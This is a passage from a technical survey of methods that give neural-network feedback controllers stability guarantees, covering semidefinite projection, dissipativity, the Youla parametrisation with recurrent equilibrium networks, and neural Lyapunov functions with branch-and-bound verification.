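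The projected controllers reached a high reward within the first few projections, and their sampled trajectories converged on every task. The unprojected controllers diverged from some starting states on every task except the car, which is stable without control. They also settled at a lower reward on the cart-pole, the pendubot and the grid. Projection increased the time per update by only a fraction on the linearised pendulum, and when Gu and colleagues compared the two methods by computing time, the projected one was still ahead.

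On the cart-pole, the car and the grid, the projected method reached its best performance in a single step. This suggests that much of its advantage comes from the starting certificate, which a linear design supplies, rather than from learning. Gu and colleagues did not compare their networks with a linear controller, so their results don't show how much the neurons contribute.

For the nonlinear pendulum, Gu and colleagues treat $x - \sin x$ as a perturbation, as Yin and colleagues did, with a sector that they justify for angles up to 1.4 radians. The theorem is stated for every starting state, but here it applies only to trajectories that stay where the sector is valid. Gu and colleagues do not add a containment inequality to identify those trajectories.

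The SDP also limits the size of the network. The number of unknowns in the SDP grows with the square of the combined number of neurons and hidden states, and the solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the number of neurons and hidden states therefore multiplies the solving time by about 64. This affects only training, since the finished controller needs no solver.

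### What the certificate covers during learning

The certificate applies to a fixed policy without exploration noise, whereas training uses noise and changes the weights. The effect of noise can be bounded by using $\sqrt{V}$ to measure the state. Without noise, each step multiplies $\sqrt{V}$ by at most $\rho$, and noise $e(k)$ on the input adds at most $c\,\|e(k)\|$ for some constant $c$. If $\rho < 1$ and the noise never exceeds $\bar e$, then $\sqrt{V}$ eventually stays below any level above $c\bar e/(1-\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.98$, which Gu and colleagues used on four tasks, that bound is $50c\bar e$. For $\rho = 1$, which they used on both pendulums, the argument gives no bound.

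Changing the weights while the plant is running is a bigger problem. The gains $K_1$ and $K_2$ above are each stable on their own, but alternating between them makes some states grow ninefold every two steps. Each projection may produce a new Lyapunov function, and a state with a small value under the old function can have a large value under the new one. This could not happen in the experiments, because each batch of trajectories used fixed weights. On a plant that cannot be reset, the engineer would have to wait for the state to settle after each update, or use one certificate for all the weights, as in the scalar box and the theorem of Jin and Lavaei.

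### An exact change of variables

The tangent set leaves out some weights that the original inequality would certify. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) remove this loss for linear plants in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*. Their controller also lets the neurons feed each other within one time step:

$$w = \varphi(\theta_{v\xi}\,\xi + \theta_{vw}\,w + \theta_{vy}\,y).$$

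Since $w$ appears on both sides, the controller has to solve an equation to find it. This form includes ordinary feedforward networks of any depth, in which $\theta_{vw}$ passes signals only from earlier layers to later ones.

For linear state feedback, the substitution $L = KS$ made the problem convex. A controller with memory needs a more elaborate version, which Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali introduced for linear controllers in 1997. Partition the Lyapunov matrix and its inverse as

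$$P = \begin{bmatrix} X & U \\ U^\top & \cdot \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} Y & V \\ V^\top & \cdot \end{bmatrix},$$

and let $\tilde\theta_0$ contain the four blocks of $\tilde\theta$ that bypass the neurons. A new unknown combines them:

$$N = T_1\,\tilde\theta_0\,T_2 + \begin{bmatrix} XA_GY & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad T_1 = \begin{bmatrix} U & XB_G \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad T_2 = \begin{bmatrix} V^\top & 0 \\ C_GY & I \end{bmatrix},$$

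where $A_G$, $B_G$ and $C_G$ are the plant's matrices. Similar unknowns, such as $\Lambda\tilde\theta_{vw}$, absorb the products with the multipliers. The stability condition is linear in all these unknowns. To recover the weights, factor $I - XY$ into $UV^\top$, which makes $T_1$ and $T_2$ invertible if the controller has as many hidden states as the plant has state variables. The weights then follow from linear equations.

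The resulting set is convex in the new unknowns but need not be convex in the weights, so it doesn't contradict the example of $K_1$ and $K_2$. The inequality also guarantees that the equation for $w$ has exactly one solution if the activation functions' slopes lie within their sectors. One diagonal block of the inequality forces $\tilde\theta_{vw}$ to shrink every vector in a norm weighted by $\Lambda$, so repeated substitution converges to that solution from any initial guess.

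A nonlinearity in the plant adds multipliers to the certificate condition, which is then no longer jointly linear in those multipliers and the other unknowns. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore alternate between projecting the controller with the plant's multipliers fixed and adjusting those multipliers with the controller fixed. Every controller along the way still has a certificate, but the method may miss better combinations of controller and multipliers.

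On a nonlinear pendulum, with a reward that penalised only the torque, the new controller with 4 neurons did slightly better than the recurrent network of Gu and colleagues with 8, even though it used a looser bound on the plant's nonlinearity. In another test, Junnarkar and colleagues fitted a small network to the pendulum and certified the controller against this learned model. The original simulated pendulum converged from all 49 starting states on a grid that included hanging positions and speeds of up to 8 radians per second. However, the certificate applies only to the learned model, and the reward in this test also favoured stability.

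### From stability to dissipativity

Stability alone places no limit on how strongly a disturbance can shake the plant. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) cover disturbances in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*. A closed loop with disturbance $d$ and performance output $e$ is dissipative if there is a nonnegative storage function $S$ such that

$$S(x(T)) - S(x(0)) \le \int_0^T s(d(t), e(t))\,dt$$

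for every trajectory and every $T \ge 0$. We can think of $S$ as stored energy and of the supply rate $s$ as the power that enters from outside. The loop then never stores more energy than it receives.

The choice of supply rate determines what the inequality proves. With $s = \gamma^2\|d\|^2 - \|e\|^2$ and zero initial storage, the integral of $s$ is nonnegative, so the $L_2$ gain from $d$ to $e$ is at most $\gamma$. If $d$ enters at the plant's input, this also bounds the effect of exploration noise. With $s = d^\top e$, the loop is passive, and connecting passive systems in feedback preserves passivity. With $s = 0$ and a positive definite quadratic $S$, the storage never increases, which proves Lyapunov stability, but proving convergence requires a strict inequality.

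The training procedure also corrects a weakness of the 2022 method. The nearest certified point in the new unknowns can be far away in the weights. After each reinforcement learning step, the 2024 algorithm therefore works as follows:

1. Search for a certificate for the updated weights. If there is one, keep the weights as they are.
2. Otherwise, project in the new unknowns, but only to obtain $P$ and $\Lambda$.
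3. With these matrices fixed, find the certified weights closest to the updated ones.

Junnarkar and colleagues report that results varied less between random seeds with this method than with training directly in the new unknowns, and that reward dropped suddenly less often. The initial check also takes less computation than the projections, because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons and theirs grows with the sixth.

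They tested the method on a pendulum whose reward depended only on the torque. An episode ended without further penalty if the pendulum fell too far, so the best strategy was to apply no torque. Two unconstrained networks, one recurrent and one feedforward, learned to let the pendulum fall. The certified network and a certified linear controller both had to keep it up. The network did so with a tenth of the linear controller's torque penalty, although the pendulum took longer to settle. Gu and colleagues did not make this comparison. It shows that a neural network can outperform a linear controller under the same guarantee, at least when the reward is not quadratic in the state and input.

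The second plant was a cart with a flexible rod. Junnarkar and colleagues trained the controller on a model of this plant, but certified it on a simpler model with a rigid rod and an uncertainty large enough to cover the flexible model. The certificate bounded the gain from an input disturbance to the state at about 0.99. The certified network received almost as much reward as the unconstrained recurrent network and far more than the linear controller. The unconstrained feedforward network received the most, but neither unconstrained network stabilised the cart.

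These results come from small networks. The next table shows the final cost on the pendulum over three seeds, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible.

| Setting | Mean cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 neurons (standard) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 32 neurons | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Projection step after every update (standard) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After every 5th update | 0.05 | 0.04 |
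| After every 20th update | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The two standard rows describe the same configuration, so differences of about 0.03 are probably noise. The rise at 32 neurons is much larger. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so the cause must be the training procedure, which Junnarkar and colleagues report became unstable. Projecting less often saves time, but the policies between projections have no guarantee, and projecting very rarely also worsens the result. The theory is for continuous time, and Junnarkar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly cover the sampled simulation.

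### Penalties, barriers and alternating optimisation

A penalty avoids the SDPs. If $E$ is the matrix that must be negative semidefinite, Junnarkar and colleagues add

$$\lambda_s \max\{0,\ \lambda_{\max}(E)\}$$

to the training loss, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\lambda_s$ a chosen weight. The Lyapunov matrix and the multipliers become trainable parameters alongside the network's weights. On the pendulum, the penalty worked about as well as projection early in training and was steadier later on. On the flexible rod it failed. A penalty strong enough for the final controller to pass the check kept the weights near their starting values, and the reward was about a quarter of what projection achieved. Weaker penalties gave higher rewards, but the controllers failed the check.

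In *Neural Network Training under Semidefinite Constraints* (2022), Pauli, Funcke and colleagues use a barrier to keep a matrix $M$ positive definite. They add $-\mu\log\det M$ to the loss, with a small $\mu > 0$, and this term grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the certified set. The barrier requires only gradients, so it can handle a non-convex inequality, and each step computes a matrix factorisation instead of solving the SDP.

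The barrier method needs certified starting weights, and a gradient step that is too long can still leave the certified set. Checking only the determinant may miss this, because a matrix with two negative eigenvalues can have a positive determinant. A safe implementation attempts a Cholesky factorisation, which exists only for positive definite matrices, and shortens the step until the factorisation succeeds. Pauli and colleagues mainly used the method to limit Lipschitz constants, so their results provide little evidence about feedback loops.

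If the network learns from recorded demonstrations, the intermediate policies never control the plant and don't need a certificate. Yin, Seiler and colleagues use this in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2021), where they minimise the imitation error while enlarging the region of attraction. As in the linear case, new unknowns replace the products of the weights with the inverse certificate matrices, which makes the stability condition an LMI. The method alternates between training the weights by gradient descent and solving an SDP for the other unknowns, with a growing penalty on any mismatch between the products and their replacements. The certificate is valid for the network only once these match, so stopping early can leave a network that imitates well but has no stability proof. The method is therefore unsuitable for learning on a live plant, where the intermediate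 policies would be in control.

Shah and Cortés (2025) avoid the problem in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* by not training the controller at all. Their plant model contains networks with fixed, pretrained weights, and includes products of the state and the input:

$$z^+ = A_0z + B_0u + \tilde D(z \otimes u) + \phi(u) + \Psi(u)z.$$

$z$ is the state, $z^+$ is the next state, $z \otimes u$ is the vector of products of each entry of $z$ with each entry of $u$, and $\phi$ and $\Psi$ are the networks. The method rewrites each nonlinearity as an uncertain matrix multiplying a signal and bounds these matrices with quadratic constraints. Some of the matrices depend only on the measured state, so the controller can use their current values, which makes it more general than a fixed linear gain. Solving LMIs in advance gives a controller that makes the target locally exponentially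 stable and keeps the state in a chosen region.

Shah and Cortés argue that adding constraints to reinforcement learning can slow it down and limit what the network can express. The solving times and the poor result with 32 neurons support the first concern. The second has less support, since the certified network came close to the unconstrained one on the flexible rod. Shah and Cortés's own design has no reward to maximise, so it can't replace reinforcement learning when the engineer wants more than stability.

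## Building stability into the architecture

Training by projection can require solving a semidefinite program at every update, and the networks trained this way had at most a few dozen neurons. Ian Manchester and co-authors at the University of Sydney propose a controller structure that makes the closed loop stable for every parameter value. Updates therefore cannot leave the certified set, so ordinary policy gradients work without constraints, projections or solvers.

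*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy class should be stable for all parameter values, exclude as few good controllers as possible, and depend smoothly on the parameters. Stability then doesn't depend on the reward, the training data or the episode length, any of which can otherwise produce an unstable policy. Training can also stop at any time and still leave a stable controller.

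### Keeping the network out of the feedback loop

Let a disturbance $w$ act on the scalar plant, so that $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)$. We keep the stabilising controller $-0.8x$ as a base and add a learned input $v$. With $u = -0.8x + v$, the loop becomes

$$x(k+1) = 0.4\,x(k) + v(k) + w(k).$$

Residual reinforcement learning computes $v$ from the state, which adds a second feedback path that can destabilise the plant. With $v = qx$, for example, each step multiplies the state by $0.4 + q$, so the loop is stable only for $q$ between −1.4 and 0.6.

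The controller can avoid this by computing $v$ from the disturbance instead. After each step it knows both states and its own input, so it can reconstruct

$$w(k) = x(k+1) - 0.4\,x(k) - v(k).$$

Let $v(k)$ depend on $w(k-1), w(k-2), \dots$ through a map $Q$. The learned input does not influence the disturbance, so $Q$ is not part of any feedback loop. A map is stable if it turns every input sequence with a finite sum of squares into an output sequence whose sum of squares is also finite. If $Q$ is stable and $w$ has a finite sum of squares, then $v$ does too, and therefore so does $x$. We can treat the starting state as a disturbance that arrives just before step 0. If no other disturbances follow, $w$ has a finite sum of squares, so $x$ does too and the state converges to zero.

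For example, $v(k) = q\,w(k-1)$ gives a stable loop for every $q$, so training only has to find a value that performs well. With $q = -0.4$, the controller is equivalent to $u = -1.2x$ and the loop reduces to $x(k+1) = w(k)$, so each disturbance disappears after one step. With $q = 100$, the loop is still stable, but a single disturbance of 1 drives the state to 100.4 before it decays.

Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera independently found this structure for linear controllers in the 1970s, and control theorists call it the Youla parametrisation. It also avoids the problem that stabilising gains do not form a convex set. The average of two stable maps is stable, so averaging the maps of two controllers in this form always gives a stabilising controller.

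### A neural network that is stable for all parameters

The map $Q$ needs memory to use past disturbances, and an ordinary recurrent network can be unstable by itself. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, construct a recurrent network that is stable for any parameter vector. With input $e$, internal state $\xi$, and neuron inputs $z$ and outputs $h$, the recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is

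$$\begin{aligned}
\xi(k+1) &= A\,\xi(k) + B_1h(k) + B_2e(k),\\
z(k) &= C_1\xi(k) + D_{11}h(k) + D_{12}e(k), \qquad h(k) = \varphi(z(k)),\\
v(k) &= C_2\xi(k) + D_{21}h(k) + D_{22}e(k),
\end{aligned}$$

plus constant biases. It is a linear dynamic system with an implicit layer of neurons inside: as in the controller of Junnarkar and colleagues, $h$ appears on both sides of its own equation. If $D_{11}$ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, the network can evaluate the neurons in order. This restricted form still includes every feedforward network and every stable linear system.

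The form of stability that Revay and colleagues use is contraction. A system is contracting if there are constants $K > 0$ and $0 \le \alpha < 1$ such that any two runs with the same input satisfy

$$\|\xi^a(k) - \xi^b(k)\| \le K\alpha^k\,\|\xi^a(0) - \xi^b(0)\|.$$

Ordinary stability concerns trajectories near one target. Contraction requires trajectories from different starting states to converge to each other under any shared input sequence, so it also covers a controller that tracks a moving reference. It doesn't determine where the trajectories end up. For example, $x(k+1) = 0.4x(k) + 3$ is contracting, but its state converges to 5 even if the target is 0.

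To prove contraction, we compare two runs with the same input and write $\Delta$ for their difference. Revay and colleagues use the matrix inequality

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - \mathcal{P} & -\mathcal{C}^\top & F^\top \\ -\mathcal{C} & 2\Lambda - \mathcal{D} - \mathcal{D}^\top & \mathcal{B}^\top \\ F & \mathcal{B} & \mathcal{P} \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

where $A = E^{-1}F$, $B_1 = E^{-1}\mathcal{B}$, $C_1 = \Lambda^{-1}\mathcal{C}$ and $D_{11} = \Lambda^{-1}\mathcal{D}$. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds a positive multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each neuron. A Schur complement and the tangent bound from the previous section show that $V = \Delta\xi^\top E^\top\mathcal{P}^{-1}E\,\Delta\xi$ satisfies

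$$V(k+1) < V(k) - 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i)$$

whenever the two runs differ. For activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1, every term of the sum is nonnegative, so $V$ falls. The middle block of the matrix also guarantees that the implicit layer has exactly one solution, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) notes.

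The earlier methods would search for weights that satisfy this inequality. Revay and colleagues generate the matrix first and read the weights from it. For any matrix $X$ and a small $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I$$

is positive definite. Partition $H$ into nine blocks that match the inequality. The last row supplies $F$, $\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{P}$, and the block $H_{21}$ supplies $-\mathcal{C}$. Half the diagonal of $H_{22}$ becomes $\Lambda$, and the entries below its diagonal become $-\mathcal{D}$. Finally,

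$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H_{11} + \mathcal{P} + Y - Y^\top\big)$$

for any matrix $Y$. All the remaining weights are free because they don't affect contraction. Training adjusts $X$, $Y$ and the free weights by gradient descent, and every value gives a contracting network.

With one internal state and no neurons, this construction reduces to $A = 2H_{31}/(H_{11} + H_{33})$. Because $H$ is positive definite, $|H_{31}|$ is smaller than $\sqrt{H_{11}H_{33}}$, which is at most $(H_{11} + H_{33})/2$. Therefore $|A| < 1$ for any $X$.

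Every contracting REN also has a finite Lipschitz constant from whole input sequences to whole output sequences. A similar construction keeps this constant below any limit the engineer chooses, which is necessary when the plant model is inexact.

### The effect of model error

Suppose the true coefficient of the scalar plant is 1.3, but the controller still assumes 1.2. The loop is now $x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + v(k) + w(k)$, and the reconstruction becomes

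$$\hat w(k) = x(k+1) - 0.4\,x(k) - v(k) = w(k) + 0.1\,x(k).$$

The term $0.1x$ closes the feedback loop again, because $v$ affects $x$, $x$ affects $\hat w$, and $\hat w$ affects $v$. Let $\|\cdot\|$ be the square root of a signal's sum of squares over time, and let $\gamma$ be the gain of $Q$, so that $\|v\| \le \gamma\|\hat w\|$. The plant with its base controller has a gain of $1/(1 - 0.5) = 2$, so $\|x\| \le 2(\|v\| + \|w\|)$ and

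$$\|\hat w\| \le \|w\| + 0.1\,\|x\| \le 1.2\,\|w\| + 0.2\,\gamma\,\|\hat w\|.$$

If $\gamma < 5$, this bounds $\|\hat w\|$ by a multiple of $\|w\|$, so the loop is stable. This follows the small-gain argument that a loop is stable if the gains around it multiply to less than 1. The same limit on $\gamma$ works for any true coefficient between 1.1 and 1.3.

The map $v(k) = q\,\hat w(k-1)$ shows that the limit is necessary. The loop is stable at $q = 4$, but at $q = 6$ the state eventually grows by about 6 per cent per step. Both values of $q$ would be safe with the exact model. The limit is also conservative, because it excludes the stable loop at $q = -6$.

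If $Q$ received the state instead of $\hat w$, the small-gain argument would allow a gain of only 0.5, a tenth as much, because $v$ has a large effect on the state. Only the part of that effect that the model fails to predict reaches $\hat w$.

Wang and Manchester (*Youla-REN*, 2021) found a similar ratio for a linearised cart-pole with a pole mass between 0.2 and 2 kilograms. Their LMI design of the base controller allowed a gain of 60 in the Youla structure, compared with about 6 for a network that received the state directly. They trained a REN with 500 neurons and 40 internal states, far more than the projection methods could handle. Its cost was within 0.55 per cent of that of the optimal linear controller designed for each pole's exact mass.

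Wang and Manchester also replaced the REN with ordinary recurrent networks. One with ReLU neurons became unstable because nothing limited its gain. Two networks with bounded internal states ended 7.7 and 9.3 per cent above the optimal cost, and these gaps grew to between 12 and 17 per cent when the cart started in a region the training data did not cover.

The Youla-REN was also trained with a cost function of $u^2$ alone, which is minimized by doing nothing and letting the pole fall. The trained controller kept the loop stable with little control effort. However, the state could settle slowly at a point other than the target, which contraction allows.

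### Nonlinear plants and partial measurements

If the controller measures only part of the state, it cannot reconstruct the disturbance directly. Barbara and colleagues use an observer, which simulates the plant and predicts the next measurement. They feed the difference between the actual and predicted measurements into $Q$.

Their main results assume that:

- the plant is contracting under the base controller, and its response to inputs and disturbances has a finite Lipschitz constant;
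- the observer also has both properties;
- the observer reproduces the plant exactly when there is no disturbance and its initial estimate is correct;
- all the functions involved are sufficiently smooth.

Under these assumptions, the guarantee depends on the plant and the kind of stability. In the table, "contraction" includes a finite Lipschitz constant, and "finite gain" means only that the response to disturbances is at most a constant multiple of their size, plus a term that depends on the starting state. Finite-gain results require only that the base loop have finite gain.

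| Plant | Measurements | Property of $Q$ and of the loop | Does every such $Q$ work? | Does the structure include every controller that works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Partial | Contraction | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear | Full state, no noise | Contraction | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear | Partial | Finite gain | Yes | Yes, if the base controller itself has finite gain |
| Nonlinear | Partial | Contraction | No | Yes, for observers and base controllers of a standard form |

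Barbara and colleagues explain the "No" with a scalar example. Leaving out its reference signal, the plant is $x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + w(k)$. The observer is a copy of the plant without $w$, with state $\hat x$, and the surprise is $x - \hat x$. At the next step the surprise is

$$0.5\,|x(k)| - 0.5\,|\hat x(k)| + w(k).$$

For a linear plant, the first two terms would be a multiple of the current surprise, and the control input would cancel out. Here they also depend on the signs and sizes of $x$ and $\hat x$, and therefore on the input, which puts $Q$ back inside a feedback loop. With a steep but contracting $Q$ and a constant disturbance of 2, trajectories from two different starting points never converge to each other.

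The trajectories stay bounded. Since $|x|$ and $|\hat x|$ differ by at most $|x - \hat x|$, each step at least halves the previous surprise, then adds the disturbance. The surprise therefore settles at 4 or less for any input. Barbara and colleagues prove more generally that disturbed trajectories converge to a tube around the undisturbed one, with a radius proportional to the largest disturbance.

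The failure in this example comes partly from the choice of observer. The plant's whole state is measurable, so a predictor that restarts from the measured state at each step would recover $w$ exactly, and the contraction guarantee would hold. With partial or noisy measurements, the engineer can't do this but can limit the gain of $Q$ instead, as for model error.

### When the structure includes all stabilising controllers

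Projection methods exclude stabilising controllers that their inequality fails to certify, whereas supporters of the Youla structure claim it excludes none. Wang, Barbara, Revay and Manchester proved this in 2022 for partially measured linear plants. In *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) prove a version for nonlinear plants that are already stable, when the controller has access to the full state and an exact model, and call the method performance boosting.

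To reproduce any controller that stabilises the plant, the proof defines $Q$ as the map from each disturbance sequence to the input that controller produces in response. $Q$ is stable because the closed loop is stable. With this $Q$, the Youla structure produces the same inputs and therefore the same trajectories. In the scalar plant, this construction turns $u = -1.2x$ into $v(k) = -0.4w(k-1)$.

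An unstable plant needs a base controller before the theorem applies. If the base controller is stable as a map from states to inputs, as $-0.8x$ is, the structure still includes every stabilising controller. If it isn't, as when it accumulates past errors without limit, Furieri and colleagues note that every stable $Q$ still keeps the closed loop stable, but the structure may leave out some stabilising controllers.

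The claim concerns all stable maps, but training searches only those that a network of finite size can represent. According to the 2022 result, RENs can approximate any contracting map with a finite Lipschitz constant. Furieri and colleagues say it is unknown whether RENs can approximate every map that is stable in the weaker sense used here. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent will find the best controller.

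These results also require stability from every starting state. No controller with limited inputs can achieve this for an unstable linear plant, so the policy $-0.8\tanh(x)$, for example, does not count as a stabilising controller here. For a motor with a torque limit, the required base controller may therefore not exist, in which case the guarantee would have to be local.

### Tests of the Youla-REN

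Barbara and colleagues tested the structure on three small simulated plants. Their training algorithm computed gradients by differentiating through the simulator, which is more precise than estimating them from sampled rewards as PPO does. The stability proof would be the same with PPO, but the experiments don't show how well PPO would train these networks.

One plant was nonlinear, with three state variables and two noisy measurements. The cost penalised only the control input, so applying no input would have minimised it but left the plant unstable. Across ten random seeds, the Youla-REN achieved a much lower cost than the base controller and kept the loop stable.

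Another test case was a linear plant from a well-known example in which the optimal controller can be arbitrarily close to instability. Youla-RENs converged smoothly to a nearly optimal cost. Residual policies, in which the same kind of network received the measurements directly, never approached that cost. Some of them looked stable for the length of a training episode but diverged in longer tests, much as the peg controllers of Song and colleagues did.

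The third plant was a linearised cart-pole whose pole had a mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms, which was not given to the controller. Barbara and colleagues used the small-gain argument to limit the gain of $Q$. They placed a filter before $Q$ to allow more gain at high frequencies, where the model error had less effect. In tests eight times as long as training, the Youla-REN was stable for every mass. Its performance was close to that of the best time-invariant linear controller designed for the known mass.

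A residual policy using a long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network performed well for most pole masses but diverged when the pole was light. Networks without a base controller often failed to stabilise the cart. A few LSTMs eventually reached a cost similar to that of the Youla-REN, but even the best was unstable in longer tests. Barbara and colleagues concede that longer episodes or more tuning might have produced stable networks.

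They removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which mattered. Performance fell when they replaced the REN with a linear map or removed the filter, and it fell most when they fed the network measurements instead of surprises while keeping a stability guarantee. This comparison is the best evidence that the structure itself helps, since both policies had a guarantee and used the same type of network. Once we account for the filters' scaling, the stated limits allowed the Youla network over 200 times as much gain as the other network.

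### The base controller and the model

The strongest practical objection to the method is that it starts from a stabilising controller and a model, which are often the hardest parts to obtain. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the structure requires a good observer. For linear plants, engineers can use LMIs to design both the base controller and the observer, but designing a contracting observer for a walking robot is still a research problem. The approach is most useful when a safe controller already exists and the engineer wants to improve it.

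The method can tolerate some model error. Furieri and colleagues prove that if the base loop and the model error both have finite gain, the real plant stays stable for every $Q$ with a small enough gain. For the scalar example, their general formula limits the gain of $Q$ to about 3.3 instead of 5, because it also allows for errors that depend on the input. The limit grows without bound as the error approaches zero, so an exact model places no limit on the gain. However, if the true coefficient of the scalar plant were 1.9, the state would grow by 10 per cent per step under the base controller alone, and limiting the gain of $Q$ could not be relied on to stop that growth.

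Furieri and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles with nonlinear drag, which had to reach their targets without hitting each other or two obstacles. A simple proportional controller brought each vehicle to its target but allowed collisions. A small REN learned to avoid collisions from 100 starting positions. The loop was still stable when they stopped training a quarter of the way through, and when they changed the vehicles' masses by 10 per cent. But they did not compute the gain of the model error, which they call cumbersome for nonlinear plants, so the mass test is evidence from simulation and does not certify stability.

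### Limits on the state

A stable loop can still enter a forbidden region, as the scalar loop with $q = 100$ shows. Furieri and colleagues call it an open problem to choose $Q$ so that state constraints are guaranteed to hold. In their vehicle test, a penalty for overshooting the target vertically by more than 0.1 reduced the share of time in violation from 67.5 to 5.4 per cent, but this does not prove that the controller is safe.

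One way to prove that the state stays within its limits is to bound the learned input. Suppose that the scalar plant must keep $|x| \le 1$ under disturbances of at most 0.1. If we clip the output of $Q$ at 0.5, any allowed state is followed by one with $|x(k+1)| \le 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1$. The interval is therefore invariant for every $Q$, and clipping doesn't make a stable map unstable.

*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) takes this approach for nonlinear plants. Its base controller guarantees that the constraints are satisfied for all disturbances and learned inputs within fixed bounds. A larger bound on the learned input generally improves performance, but it can make the invariant set too small to be practical.

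A projection layer after the controller could also enforce the constraints and would intervene only near the boundary. But its corrections depend on the state, so they create another feedback path that the Youla theorem doesn't cover, and so the combined controller would need its own stability proof.

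## Learning the certificate as a second network and verifying it

A quadratic Lyapunov function can certify only an ellipsoid of starting states, whatever the shape of the true region of attraction. Polynomials are more flexible, but some very simple systems are globally asymptotically stable and still have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, as Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, first presented in 2019. They train a neural network as the Lyapunov function instead.

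The certificate network's weights don't enter the Lyapunov condition linearly, so an SDP can't find them. Instead, training produces a candidate by gradient descent, and a separate verifier either proves that the candidate meets the condition or searches for a state where the condition fails. Since the proof concerns only the final networks, training can use any heuristic, even an unreliable one. The plant can be any function that the verifier can bound, including one with trigonometric terms or other neural networks. The finished controller runs without a solver, and the method doesn't require a stabilising base controller.

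### Training against counterexamples

In discrete time, training adjusts the policy and $V$ together to reduce the average violation over $N$ sampled states,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max\big(0,\; V(x_i^+) - (1-\kappa)V(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i^+$ is the state that follows $x_i$ and $\kappa$ is the required fractional decrease per step. The form of $V$ can take care of the other conditions. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

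$$V(x) = |\phi(x) - \phi(0)| + \|(\varepsilon I + R^\top R)\,x\|_1,$$

where $\phi$ is a network, $R$ a trainable matrix and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. This function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights.

The training loop is known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Reduce the loss on the current samples.
2. Search for states that violate the condition.
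3. Add them to the samples and train again.
4. When the search finds no more violations, prove that none exist.

The loss contains no reward and trains the policy to be certifiable. Reinforcement learning, if used at all, only provides the starting weights.

Zero loss on the samples does not prove that the certificate condition holds at every state. For example, with the policy $u = -0.8\tanh(x)$ on the scalar plant, $V = x^2$ and $\kappa = 0$, the loop diverges from any state where $|x|$ is greater than about 3.997. If states are sampled uniformly between −4.05 and 4.05, about 1.3 per cent of that range violates the condition, and 100 samples will include no violating state about one time in four.

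### Proving the decrease one interval at a time

The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic. Suppose the closed loop is $x^+ = 1.2x - 0.8\tanh(x)$ and we want to prove that $V = x^2$ decreases for every $x$ between 1 and 2. On this interval $1.2x$ is at most 2.4 and $0.8\tanh(x)$ is at least 0.609, so $x^+$ is at most 1.791 and the next value of $V$ is at most 3.21. The current value may be as low as 1, so the check fails. $V$ does decrease on the whole interval, but interval arithmetic again ignores dependence and combines the largest $1.2x$, at $x = 2$, with the smallest $\tanh(x)$, at $x = 1$.

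Splitting the interval reduces this error:

| Interval | Next $V$ at most | Present $V$ at least | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3.21 | 1 | no |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.42 | 1 | no |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.81 | 2.25 | no |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.79 | 1 | yes |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.56 | yes |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 1.89 | 2.25 | yes |
| 1.75 to 2 | 2.71 | 3.06 | yes |

This repeated splitting is called branch and bound.

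Tighter bounds require fewer splits. Between 1 and 2, the graph of $\tanh$ lies above the straight line through its end points, which gives $x^+ \le 1.038x - 0.447$. This is at least 0.37 below $x$ on this interval. Since $x^+$ is also positive, $V$ decreases, so one bound replaces seven. This works because the linear bound keeps both terms as functions of the same $x$.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, applies such linear bounds to the whole expression $V(x) - V(x^+)$, including the plant, the policy and the Lyapunov network. In the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain that the program passes the bounds backwards from the output until only the state remains. The result has the form $a^\top x + b$, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. If this minimum isn't positive, the program splits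 the box, often along the variable with the largest product of $|a_i|$ and box width. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

### The neighbourhood of the target

Splitting the region into smaller intervals never completes the proof near the target. On the interval from 0 to $w$, the interval check bounds the next $V$ above by $1.44w^2$ and the present $V$ below by 0, so it fails however small $w$ is. Intervals that start at some small $a > 0$ succeed only if they are narrower than about $a/2$. About a dozen of them cover the range from 0.01 to 1, but reaching zero would take infinitely many. This happens because $V$ and its decrease both vanish at the target, while a bound always has some error.

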